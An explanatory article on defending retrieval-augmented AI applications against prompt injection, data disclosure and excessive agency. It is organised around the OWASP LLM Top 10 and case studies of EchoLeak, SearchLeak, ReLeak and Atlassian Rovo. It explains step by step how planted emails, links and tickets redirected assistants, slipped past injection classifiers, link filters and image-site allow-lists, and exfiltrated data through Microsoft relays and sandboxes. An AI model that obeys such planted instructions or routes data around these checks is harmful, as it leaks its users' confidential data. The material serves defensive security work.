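# Combining defences against prompt injection, data leakage and excessive agency in retrieval-augmented applications

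## Retrieval-augmented applications and three OWASP risks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents it was not trained on. An application fetches relevant passages from a document store and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Companies use RAG to make manuals, policies, case files and email searchable in plain language. Many of these applications also have tools, which are software functions, such as a database lookup or an email sender, that the application runs when the model generates a request.

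The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains a list of the ten main risks to applications built on large language models. The list has no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency are the top three risks in the 2026 edition. In a RAG application with tools, they can be successive stages of one attack. A planted document redirects the model, the model reads confidential data, and the data leaves through a tool or some other output channel. It therefore makes little sense to choose defences for each risk separately.

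### From indexing to display

A software company might build an assistant for its support staff. The assistant indexes the company's product manuals, internal notes and the tickets that customers file. Staff can ask it questions, and it can also look up a customer's account, send email and issue refunds.

The application indexes its documents before users ask any questions. It gathers them into a knowledge base, the collection it will later retrieve from, and splits each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The application stores each chunk's text with its vector. A chunk from a manual and a chunk from a customer's ticket are stored in the same format, and nothing distinguishes them unless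 the developer records where each came from.

Retrieval begins when a member of staff asks, say, why a customer's data export keeps failing. The embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the application compares it with the vector *c* of each chunk. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The application takes the chunks with the highest scores. The score does not depend on who may read a chunk or who wrote it. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from a cloud-security company, gives the example of a query that matches both a public help page and a confidential personnel record, so the retriever returns both. A stranger's ticket is scored in the same way as the official manual, and for an unusual fault it may well rank higher,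 because customers describe faults in much the same words that support staff use when they ask about them.

The application next assembles the context, which is everything the model reads for one answer: the developer's instructions (often called the system prompt), the retrieved chunks, any tool results and the user's question. Developers usually label these parts, but the labels are text too. As Respan explains, the model receives all of it as one stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, with no enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so that a value can never become a command, but language models have no equivalent.

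The model generates text from the context. Part of that text may be a tool request, which names a function and its arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, possibly through many rounds. The model has no direct access to the account database, so any limits on the lookup are in the code that performs it.

The last step is display, typically in a browser, which turns the model's text into a page with headings, links and images. To load an image, the browser sends a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can contain data. Display can therefore be an exit route (any channel through which data can leave the application), just as the email tool can.

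The parts of the context differ widely in who can write to them:

| Part of the context | Who can write to it in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company's developers |
| Chunks from manuals | Technical writers and anyone else with editing rights |
| Chunks from internal notes | Any employee, including text that employees paste in from outside |
| Chunks from tickets | Any customer |
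| Results of an account lookup | The company's systems, and the customer for fields such as name and company |
| The question | The member of staff, plus whatever that person copies into it |

The tickets are the obvious route for prompt injection, but the notes and account records should also be trusted less than their location suggests, because they can contain text from outside the company. An employee might copy a customer's email into an internal note, or a customer might fill in a profile field that a tool later returns to the model.

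### Injection, disclosure and agency

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The user may type the instructions (direct prompt injection), or somebody may plant them in content that the application retrieves (indirect prompt injection).

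For a RAG application, the important difference is authority. A staff member who types a manipulative request into the support assistant already has a right to much of what the assistant can reach, while a customer who plants instructions in a ticket has a right to almost none of it. Yet the model reads the customer's instructions during a staff session, with staff access. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority on an outsider's behalf. The attacker does not have to be present. Respan points out that an injection stored in a document collection affects every later session that reads from it. The planted text need not be visible on screen or readable by a person, and the 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images and audio.

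Practitioners have become less hopeful about preventing prompt injection. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that three years earlier it had seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw that sufficient care could largely avoid. Wilson now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that because instructions and data share one channel, every mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack without bringing it to zero.

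Sensitive information disclosure is the OWASP category for confidential data reaching someone not entitled to it. This can happen without an attacker, as when the support assistant retrieves a manager's note about a planned price rise and quotes it to a trainee, even though every component worked as built. The 2026 entry also covers a broad range of channels. Respan lists the final answer, tool-call arguments, logs, the model's written reasoning, stored embeddings and response times, and recommends the same redaction rules for all of them. For example, a support assistant that never shows a card number on screen may still write one into a log that fifty engineers can open.

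An application has excessive agency when it is given more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model malfunction. The cause can be an injection or a badly worded request that the model misreads.

OWASP names three root causes of excessive agency. The first is excessive functionality, as when a developer needs a tool that reads documents and picks a third-party one that can also modify and delete them. The support assistant would have this fault if its email tool could write to any address when the task is to answer existing customers. The second is excessive permissions, where a tool connects to other systems under an identity that has more access than the tool needs. In OWASP's example, an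 extension meant to read the current user's files logs in with a privileged account that can open everybody's. An account lookup that runs under one master login has the same fault. The third is excessive autonomy, where the application carries out high-impact actions without independent approval, as the support assistant would if it issued refunds on the model's request alone.

The three causes are independent. A refund tool that has few functions and runs under an account with few permissions still has too much autonomy if nobody confirms the payment.

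Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to this advice as a whole. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and close its own security gaps, and that limiting its agency leaves an organisation with a less capable and less secure system. The argument has some force for systems that maintain software, but it is weaker for a support assistant, because reading accounts unrelated to the question does not help it fix its own security gaps.

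### How the three combine

OWASP illustrates excessive agency with a mailbox assistant, and the scenario contains all three risks. The assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. It only needs to read mail, but the extension the developer chose can also send it. An attacker sends the user an email with planted instructions. When the assistant reads the email to summarise it, the model follows the instructions, and the application searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker.

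Prompt injection gives the attacker control of the model, but without access to data and a way to send it out, the attacker could do little more than cause a bad summary. The contents of the inbox are confidential, but the user is entitled to read them, so disclosure occurs only when they are sent to someone else. The unneeded send function makes this possible. OWASP suggests a read-only extension, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send". All three act on the last stage of the attack, and none depends on the model recognising that the planted email is malicious.

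The same attack on the support assistant would start with a customer's ticket. The system indexes the ticket, which may go unretrieved for weeks until a staff member asks a question that closely resembles it. The model then requests account lookups and passes the results to the email tool. The company wants its assistant to send email, so it cannot use OWASP's simplest remedy, which is to remove the function. It has to restrict the tool instead, which is considerably harder. An attacker could also target the refund tool to steal money without taking any confidential data.

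OWASP's 2026 edition arranges all ten of its categories similarly. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes the arrangement as a target with three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring holds conditions that transmit and amplify an attack, especially excessive agency. The centre holds the final harms: disclosure of confidential data, runaway consumption of resources, and misinformation. The mailbox attack moves through the rings from the outside to the centre. A fraudulent refund fits less well, because it ends in none of the harms at the centre. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency fits the refund better, because it covers effects on the integrity and availability of connected systems as well as on confidentiality.

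Four of the other categories also bear on a RAG application. The definitions here follow Respan's summary of the 2026 text.

| Category | 2026 number | 2025 number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | LLM05 | LLM04 | Manipulation of data at any point where a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses it, including training |
| Hidden context exposure | LLM08 | LLM07, as "system prompt leakage" | Extraction or reconstruction of instructions and operating details in the context that users are not meant to see |
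| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM09 | LLM08 | Flaws in similarity search and in the store of vectors, such as retrieval across customer boundaries |
| Improper output handling | LLM10 | LLM05 | Too little validation of the model's output before another component uses it |

In the support assistant, a ticket that misstates the refund policy can corrupt an answer even if it contains no instructions, which is closer to poisoning than to injection. Attackers can also exploit vector weaknesses without planting instructions. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, notes that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents despite authentication.

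Attackers can often use exposed hidden context to prepare another attack. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who extracts only the descriptions of the available tools. The attacker obtains no password and breaks no rule, but learns the tools' names and parameters and can aim later injections at them. SecureFlag advises assuming that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context and keeping credentials out of it. Improper output handling concerns what happens after the model generates its output. Invicti, a vendor of application-security tools, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry now explicitly includes displays that automatically fetch outside resources named in the model's output, which is the image route described earlier.

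### The 2026 ranking and its evidence

OWASP published the current edition at the beginning of August 2026. Earlier editions ranked risks entirely by a vote of practitioners. This edition gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one-quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers sorted 6,639. The other 1,075, about one in seven, lacked enough detail and were left out of the ranking.

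The project leaders deliberately limited the weight of the incident data to a quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes them as saying that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. That weight was still enough to move an entry where votes and incidents differed sharply. Misinformation, which voters had placed near the bottom, rose two places because it was so common in the incident record.

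Prompt injection is LLM01 in the new numbering, sensitive information disclosure is LLM02 and excessive agency is LLM03. The first two have the same numbers as in the 2025 edition. Excessive agency was LLM06 in 2025, which is now the number for unbounded consumption, so a security questionnaire that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese developers' site, found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, which added to the confusion.

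In this edition, OWASP also limits the list to the model as a component inside an application. A separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which first appeared in December 2025, covers models that act using tools, keep memory between sessions and have downstream effects. The support assistant's developers need both lists because it issues refunds as well as answering questions.

The evidence for the top three rankings is uneven. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' fears about disclosure closely match what the incidents contain. Help Net Security reports that both votes and data supported a higher ranking for excessive agency. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, and would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone.

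OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if victims failed to notice, or if companies noticed and kept quiet. Classification could also lower the count. An attack like the one on the mailbox begins as an injection and ends as a disclosure, so it is unlikely to be filed under injection if the record describes only the stolen data. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many applications were exposed, how many attempts they faced and what defences each had, and a collection of reported incidents does not include that information.

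Invicti goes further than OWASP and concludes that the low count means the defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both could be true if the protection comes mostly from the software around the model, but the counts do not show which defence stopped an attack, or at what stage. Detailed accounts of single attacks, such as those on Microsoft 365 Copilot, are more useful for finding that out.

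OWASP's practical advice is the same whichever way this question is answered. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, the project leaders write, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," and recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth explained to ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. A model-reliant defence, such as a classifier that looks for planted instructions, works only if a model judges correctly. A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model has read. For instance, the support assistant's email tool could reject every address except the one on the open ticket. That rule would hold however an attacker worded the instructions, but it would not help if the attacker had filed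 the ticket.

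## Microsoft 365 Copilot and attacks that passed several defences

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, Teams chats and files on OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's storage and document-sharing services), and gives what it finds to a language model. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. A stranger can therefore add text to its knowledge base, much as a customer can add text to the support assistant's by filing a ticket.

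Microsoft put several defences between an incoming email and the outside world, so Copilot is a good test of whether any one of them would have been enough. Security researchers got data past those defences in 2025 and twice more in 2026. Their reports describe the defence at each stage and why it failed.

### EchoLeak from inbox to exit

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the 2025 attack and named it EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. It was a zero-click attack, meaning that it worked as long as the victim kept using Copilot, even if they never opened the email or followed a link.

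*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an email from outside the organisation. Copilot could retrieve this email like any other message in the mailbox. The attacker's main difficulty at this stage was making the email relevant to enough questions, since a message with a single vector comes up only for questions that resemble it. However, a long message is split into many chunks, each with its own vector, and Aim Labs' test email came up for questions on various topics.

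The email then had to pass Microsoft's classifiers for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. These classifiers are meant to stop planted instructions before they reach the model, but they missed this email. Ravia explains that a classifier has great difficulty distinguishing instructions to a model from the instructions to people that are common in ordinary business email. Good examples of real injections are also scarce, so there is little data to train a classifier on.

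Once the model was following the planted instructions, the next defence was the permission check. Microsoft says that Copilot only reaches data the user may already view, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. In EchoLeak the check worked as built but gave no protection, because it applied the victim's permissions to instructions written by someone else, and the victim was entitled to everything the model read. The attack could take anything in the model's context, including earlier chat messages, retrieved documents and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

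Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, but Ravia argues that a narrower name helps people build narrower defences. Ravia compares it to stack overflows, a kind of memory error for which programmers developed a specific safeguard that would make little sense for memory errors in general. Aim has a commercial interest in this argument because it has developed a guardrail against scope violations, but the argument is still reasonable.

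The attacker still had to get the data out, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click on them. Its answers are in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting that allows several ways to write the same link. The filter caught the usual form but missed others that still displayed as working links. It had the same gap for images, which was worse because images load without a click.

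Another defence, the page's content security policy, did stop the attack for a while. The policy listed the sites from which the browser could load images, which included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. The researchers searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser contacted a permitted Microsoft server, as the policy required, and that server contacted the attacker's.

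Copilot also normally mentions the sources it has used, and a mention of the email might have made the victim suspicious. The planted instructions stopped Copilot from mentioning it.

| Stage | Defence | Kind of defence | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters retrieval | None that excluded it | – | Data and model poisoning |
| Model reads the email | XPIA classifiers | Model-reliant | Prompt injection |
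| Model reads confidential data | Check on the user's permissions | Deterministic | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Application prepares the answer | Link and image filter | Deterministic | Improper output handling |
| Browser displays the answer | List of permitted image sites | Deterministic | Improper output handling |
| User reads the answer | Mention of sources | Model-reliant | Prompt injection |

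Ravia assigns EchoLeak to prompt injection, disclosure and poisoning, using OWASP's 2025 numbering. Improper output handling also applies, because both exit defences dealt with what happened to the model's text after it was produced. Excessive agency applies less clearly. In OWASP's mailbox example, the attacker used a send function that the assistant did not need, but EchoLeak used no email tool, so removing one would have made no difference. If Copilot had excessive agency, it was because every question could draw on everything the employee could open.

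Three of the five defences in the table were deterministic, and they failed because their rules left gaps. The permission check covered the wrong person, the link filter covered too few notations, and the image rule covered the browser but not the servers that the browser was allowed to contact. A deterministic defence is reliable only for the cases its rule covers, and an attacker will look for the others. These gaps are easier to repair than those in a classifier. A developer can add a missing notation to a filter and test that it works, whereas a classifier that has learned to catch one malicious email may still miss another.

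The defences did hinder the attackers. The link filter blocked the first design, the image rule blocked the second, and the SharePoint version needed the victim's help. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, likewise describes a chain of bypasses. The team completed the chain only by revising its attack after each failure, and a less persistent attacker might have given up at the link filter.

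### The repair, and SearchLeak a year later

Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the EchoLeak vulnerability. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the company first tried to block the attack's pathways in each affected application. This failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many places to attack. A fix was ready by April, but engineers found further vulnerabilities in May and had to delay it. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, thought a lasting solution would require companies to fundamentally redesign how they build AI agents.

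Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

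In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published another attack on the same product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's email, meetings and files. The attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. The link contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query's text as instructions.

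Unlike EchoLeak, this attack put its instructions where the user's own question goes, although the user had not written them. A defence that inspects only retrieved documents would therefore miss them. Varonis had found the same weakness earlier in the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised to find it in the enterprise version too, which was supposed to have additional guardrails.

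The output defence failed because it ran too late. Microsoft's sanitiser turned any active page elements in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it generates them, so the browser requested an image in the unfinished answer before the sanitiser ran. The sanitiser would have worked if Microsoft had applied it to each piece of text before displaying it, as Varonis recommends.

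The browser still blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. But the list of permitted image sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image-search function fetches any address it receives. Bing's servers made the outside request, and the browser's policy does not apply to them. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way. Whatever Microsoft changed in 2025, it left at least one permitted service that would fetch an outside address.

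Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the injected query there would have been no image, without the delay the sanitiser would have neutralised it, and without Bing the browser would have blocked the request. Fixing any one weakness would have stopped this attack, which is the best argument for having several defences, as long as the attacker cannot find a substitute for the weakness that was fixed.

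Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it on its own servers. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. A security team that prioritises by score would have ranked SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, although both exposed whatever the victim could open.

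### ReLeak and the exits beyond the browser

The researchers who found EchoLeak returned to Copilot in 2026, by then working for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three more zero-click attacks, each starting from an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts. Microsoft's XPIA defences again failed to stop the attacks, and Copilot again read data under the victim's permissions. The attacks differ in how they sent the data out.

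| Identifier | Exit route | Why the existing rule did not stop it | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | An image in Copilot's answer | The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server | 15 November |
| CVE-2026-124132 | A link inside a file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background services fetched the link, with no browser involved | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran | The code got around the network restrictions on its isolated environment | 17 September |

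The image route resembles SearchLeak's. Varonis had publicly warned in June that data could leak through any permitted site that fetches URLs on behalf of others. Bing could still be used as a relay when Cato reported the flaws it had found to Microsoft, at least six weeks later.

In the second attack, Copilot put confidential data into a link inside a new document. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background processes fetched the link, even after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A content security policy is an instruction to a browser about one page, so it did not apply to these background processes. A user who noticed something odd could not have prevented the leak by closing the chat.

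The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that runs Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The researchers found ways to send data out of the sandbox, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. A customer who had read the documentation carefully would have ruled out the code interpreter as a way for data to leak.

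Excessive agency, which was marginal in EchoLeak, is central to these last two attacks. The tools for creating files and running code both let the model affect things outside the conversation. In OWASP's terms, the sandbox had excessive permissions, because it could reach the internet when its task did not require that and its designers had not intended it. The file tool is a harder case, because users want Copilot to create documents and documents often contain links. The fault lay in combining that tool with a service that automatically followed the links.

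The attacks also show a limit to Varonis's point about necessary links. An attack has to get through every stage, from retrieval to exit, so one defence that holds at any stage will stop it. Within the exit stage, however, the attacker needs only one open route. Cato did not demonstrate the three ReLeak routes running together, but each worked independently, so closing the image route would have left the documents and the sandbox open.

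Cato's researchers, whose company sells AI security, concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. The record is more mixed, because Microsoft made the repairs faster this time. Punto Informatico dates the reports to between 29 July and 20 August, so no repair took as long as four months. But the classifiers failed at the same stage as in 2025, and Microsoft had meanwhile given Copilot more ways to act, which the researchers said gives attackers more ways to exploit that weakness.

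### Atlassian's Rovo

Findings from August 2026 about Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, make it less likely that the five attacks on Copilot were due to carelessness at Microsoft. Rovo searches Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. Researchers published two separate attacks on it, which between them used both entrances described above.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the instructions came from content that Rovo processed, as in EchoLeak. Rovo then sent out Jira tickets and Confluence documents through its tool for retrieving web addresses, without needing anyone's approval. The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search, because that setting left the retrieval tool working. An administrator might well have assumed that the setting stopped Rovo from contacting outside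 sites. As with Copilot's image rule and Bing's servers, the restriction applied to one component, but a different component made the request.

Like SearchLeak, the other attack used a link that carried a prompt. The Hacker News (2026) describes its disclosure on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws to companies. After the victim clicked the link once, Rovo found information that the victim could access and sent it out in an image request. The researcher demonstrated this with a private API key (a credential that lets one program use another) stored in Confluence.

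Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July, but neither disclosure stated whether that change affected the document route. PromptArmor's report, which appeared nearly a month later, still described Rovo as vulnerable, and The Hacker News had found no update to it by 8 August.

Two vendors are a small sample, and researchers tend to choose prominent products, but the pattern predates both cases. On the day EchoLeak was published, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and traced them to the same combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Any useful workplace assistant is likely to have the first two.

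### Exploitation and frequency

Microsoft has patched all five Copilot flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. For EchoLeak, Ravia reports that Microsoft, which runs the servers the data would have passed through, confirmed that no customers were affected. For SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer-security team, describes a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. For ReLeak, Cato stated that it was not aware of any affected customers. This is a weaker assurance, because an outside research team cannot inspect other companies' accounts. PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* found no public confirmation that anyone had exploited the Rovo flaws.

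Victims would have had little to notice. In EchoLeak, the answer did not mention the email, and the browser contacted only Microsoft. ReLeak is also difficult to check independently while details are missing. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on it, only the sandbox flaw had a public record, with a severity score of 8.6. The other two identifiers were still marked "reserved", so their entries had no details.

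Such a demonstration proves that a path existed through a particular set of defences at a particular time, and is strong evidence against any claim that one of those defences was sufficient. It doesn't provide an attack success rate, because researchers revise an attack until it works, then publish that version. Ravia recounts several dead ends, but not how many attempts the team made or what share of employees' questions retrieved the email. Such reports also omit attacks that the XPIA classifiers stopped, so the classifiers may be catching nearly all attacks or only a few. To find out, someone has to run a fixed set of attacks with each defence switched on and off, and count both failures and successes.

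## Controlling what is indexed and who can retrieve it

In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot searched an email from a stranger just as it searched the employee's own files. Before the model reads anything, developers can control which documents enter the knowledge base and which chunks a search returns to each user. These controls are mostly deterministic, and they work well against people who ask for data they have no right to see. They offer much less protection when an authorised user retrieves a document that an attacker has planted.

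### Preparing documents for the index

An indexing program should record where each document came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends storing who added it, when and under what authority. In the support assistant, each chunk of a ticket would carry the customer's identifier and a label showing that someone outside the company wrote it. The label doesn't block anything by itself, but later rules need it to treat outside text differently.

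Such labels can be wrong. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) distinguishes outsiders, who must find an upload form or another public entry point, from insiders, who already have write access. Insiders include well-meaning employees who upload a compromised document without checking it. If an employee pastes a customer's email into an internal note, that text would also carry the employee's name.

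Documents can also contain text that readers never see. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a citizen sends a government department a scanned attachment containing text that the model can read but people can't see, which leads a chain of AI agents to prepare an unjustified refund. An indexing program can reduce this risk by extracting only the text displayed on the page, or by holding back files whose extracted text differs from what is displayed. Neither measure affects visible instructions, which may also go unnoticed if nobody reads the document before the model processes it.

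Redaction removes data that no answer should contain. API keys and card numbers have recognisable formats, so ordinary code can find them and replace them with placeholders before indexing. An injection then cannot retrieve them from the knowledge base, although it might still reach them if a tool can open the original document. *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, a 2026 paper on anonymisation, gives another reason to redact before indexing: companies often send documents to an outside embedding service and keep the vectors in a database they do not fully control, so sensitive details may leave before any user asks a question.

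Names and other personal details are harder to detect. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a pattern which treats any two capitalised words as a name will flag many phrases that are not names. Removing too much also makes documents harder to find. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, reports that anonymising names and similar details can reduce recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds, by up to 35%.

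Quarantine is the strictest measure for text from outsiders. The application keeps such text out of the main index until an employee has reviewed it, or stores it in a separate index that ordinary questions do not search. A classifier can also scan the text for instructions, though it will miss some. Quarantining old tickets would make the support assistant less useful, because they often explain how to fix faults that the manuals do not mention. As a compromise, the application can search a customer's tickets only while staff are working on that customer's case, so that a planted ticket can affect far fewer sessions.

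### How a planted document takes effect

A planted document does harm only if the search returns it and the model then believes it or acts on it. In PoisonedRAG, an attack first published in 2024, the attacker chose a question and planted text that met both conditions, leading the model to a wrong answer. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate for PoisonedRAG with a single planted document and the model LLaMA-2-7B.

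Research on indirect prompt injection often assumed that the malicious text would be retrieved. Experimenters placed it directly in the context, or had the user ask about the one email that contained it. Chang and colleagues tested retrieval itself on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions for each collection, added one malicious document per question, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Without tuning for retrieval, the document never appeared. After they tuned it to the question and the embedding model, it appeared almost every time in most collections, and the tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

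The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the quality of the competing documents did. In a collection of web passages, the fifth-best legitimate document had a similarity score of up to 0.82 where the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. A support knowledge base probably has few documents on unusual faults, so a planted ticket about one would have little competition.

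The attack targets particular questions, so the attacker has to guess roughly what users will ask. It works best when the attacker knows which embedding model the application uses. OpenAI's model retrieved only 10% of the documents tuned on a small open model. The team did not test systems that combine vector search with keyword search or use another model to reorder the results.

It did test three defences at the retrieval stage, and an adaptive attack defeated the two that had shown some promise. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced retrieval of the malicious documents by less than 10% in most collections, and the attack recovered fully once the team tuned those documents to several wordings. A filter for unnatural text detected the first version of the documents, but the team revised them until they scored as more natural than the legitimate ones. Hiding random words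 from the embedding model had little effect even on the original attack.

Whether the model acts on a retrieved document varies much more. Chang and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o, now an old model, and planted emails containing instructions to run a harmful program. The assistant retrieved the emails every time but ran the program in only 2% to 4% of trials. In a system of several cooperating agents built on the same model, the rate rose to 80%, and the program stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from a trusted agent, not the email behind it. A newer model might refuse more often, but replacing the model that writes the answers does not change what the search returns.

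### Voting across documents

When a model reads all the retrieved chunks together, one planted chunk can change how the model treats the others. Robust aggregation, used in designs such as RobustRAG, prevents this by having the model answer the question from each chunk separately and then combining the answers.

Suppose a member of staff asks the support assistant how many days customers have to request a refund, and the search returns five chunks. Four come from legitimate documents and give 30, while a planted ticket gives 90. Ordinary code counts the answers, and 30 wins by four votes to one. If the attacker gets a second ticket into the results, 30 still wins by three to two, but with a third, 90 wins. In general, if *h* legitimate chunks give the right answer and *m* planted chunks give the same wrong one, the right answer wins when *h* > *m*. Liu and colleagues note that some defences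 of this type have a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the number of poisoned passages stays below a set limit.

The defence therefore assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the chunks that the search returns. An attacker who controls only a small share of the knowledge base may still break that assumption, for example if their tickets take three of the five places in the results. The application can use its source labels to accept only one chunk from each customer, although an attacker may open several accounts. Agreement between documents is also weak evidence when one person could have written them all. Liu and colleagues cite an attack in which such collusion got past 70.3% of the checks in a defence that used several agents as auditors.

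Voting suits short factual questions that several documents answer. It is less useful when an employee asks why one customer's export failed, because only one document may contain the explanation. It also requires a separate model call for each chunk. Those calls must run without tools, or a planted chunk could trigger an email before the application counts any votes.

### Copying permissions to chunks

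Similarity scores do not take account of who may read a document, so the application has to add that condition. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define secure retrieval for a query *q* and a user *u* as returning only those documents *d* that satisfy

relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy.

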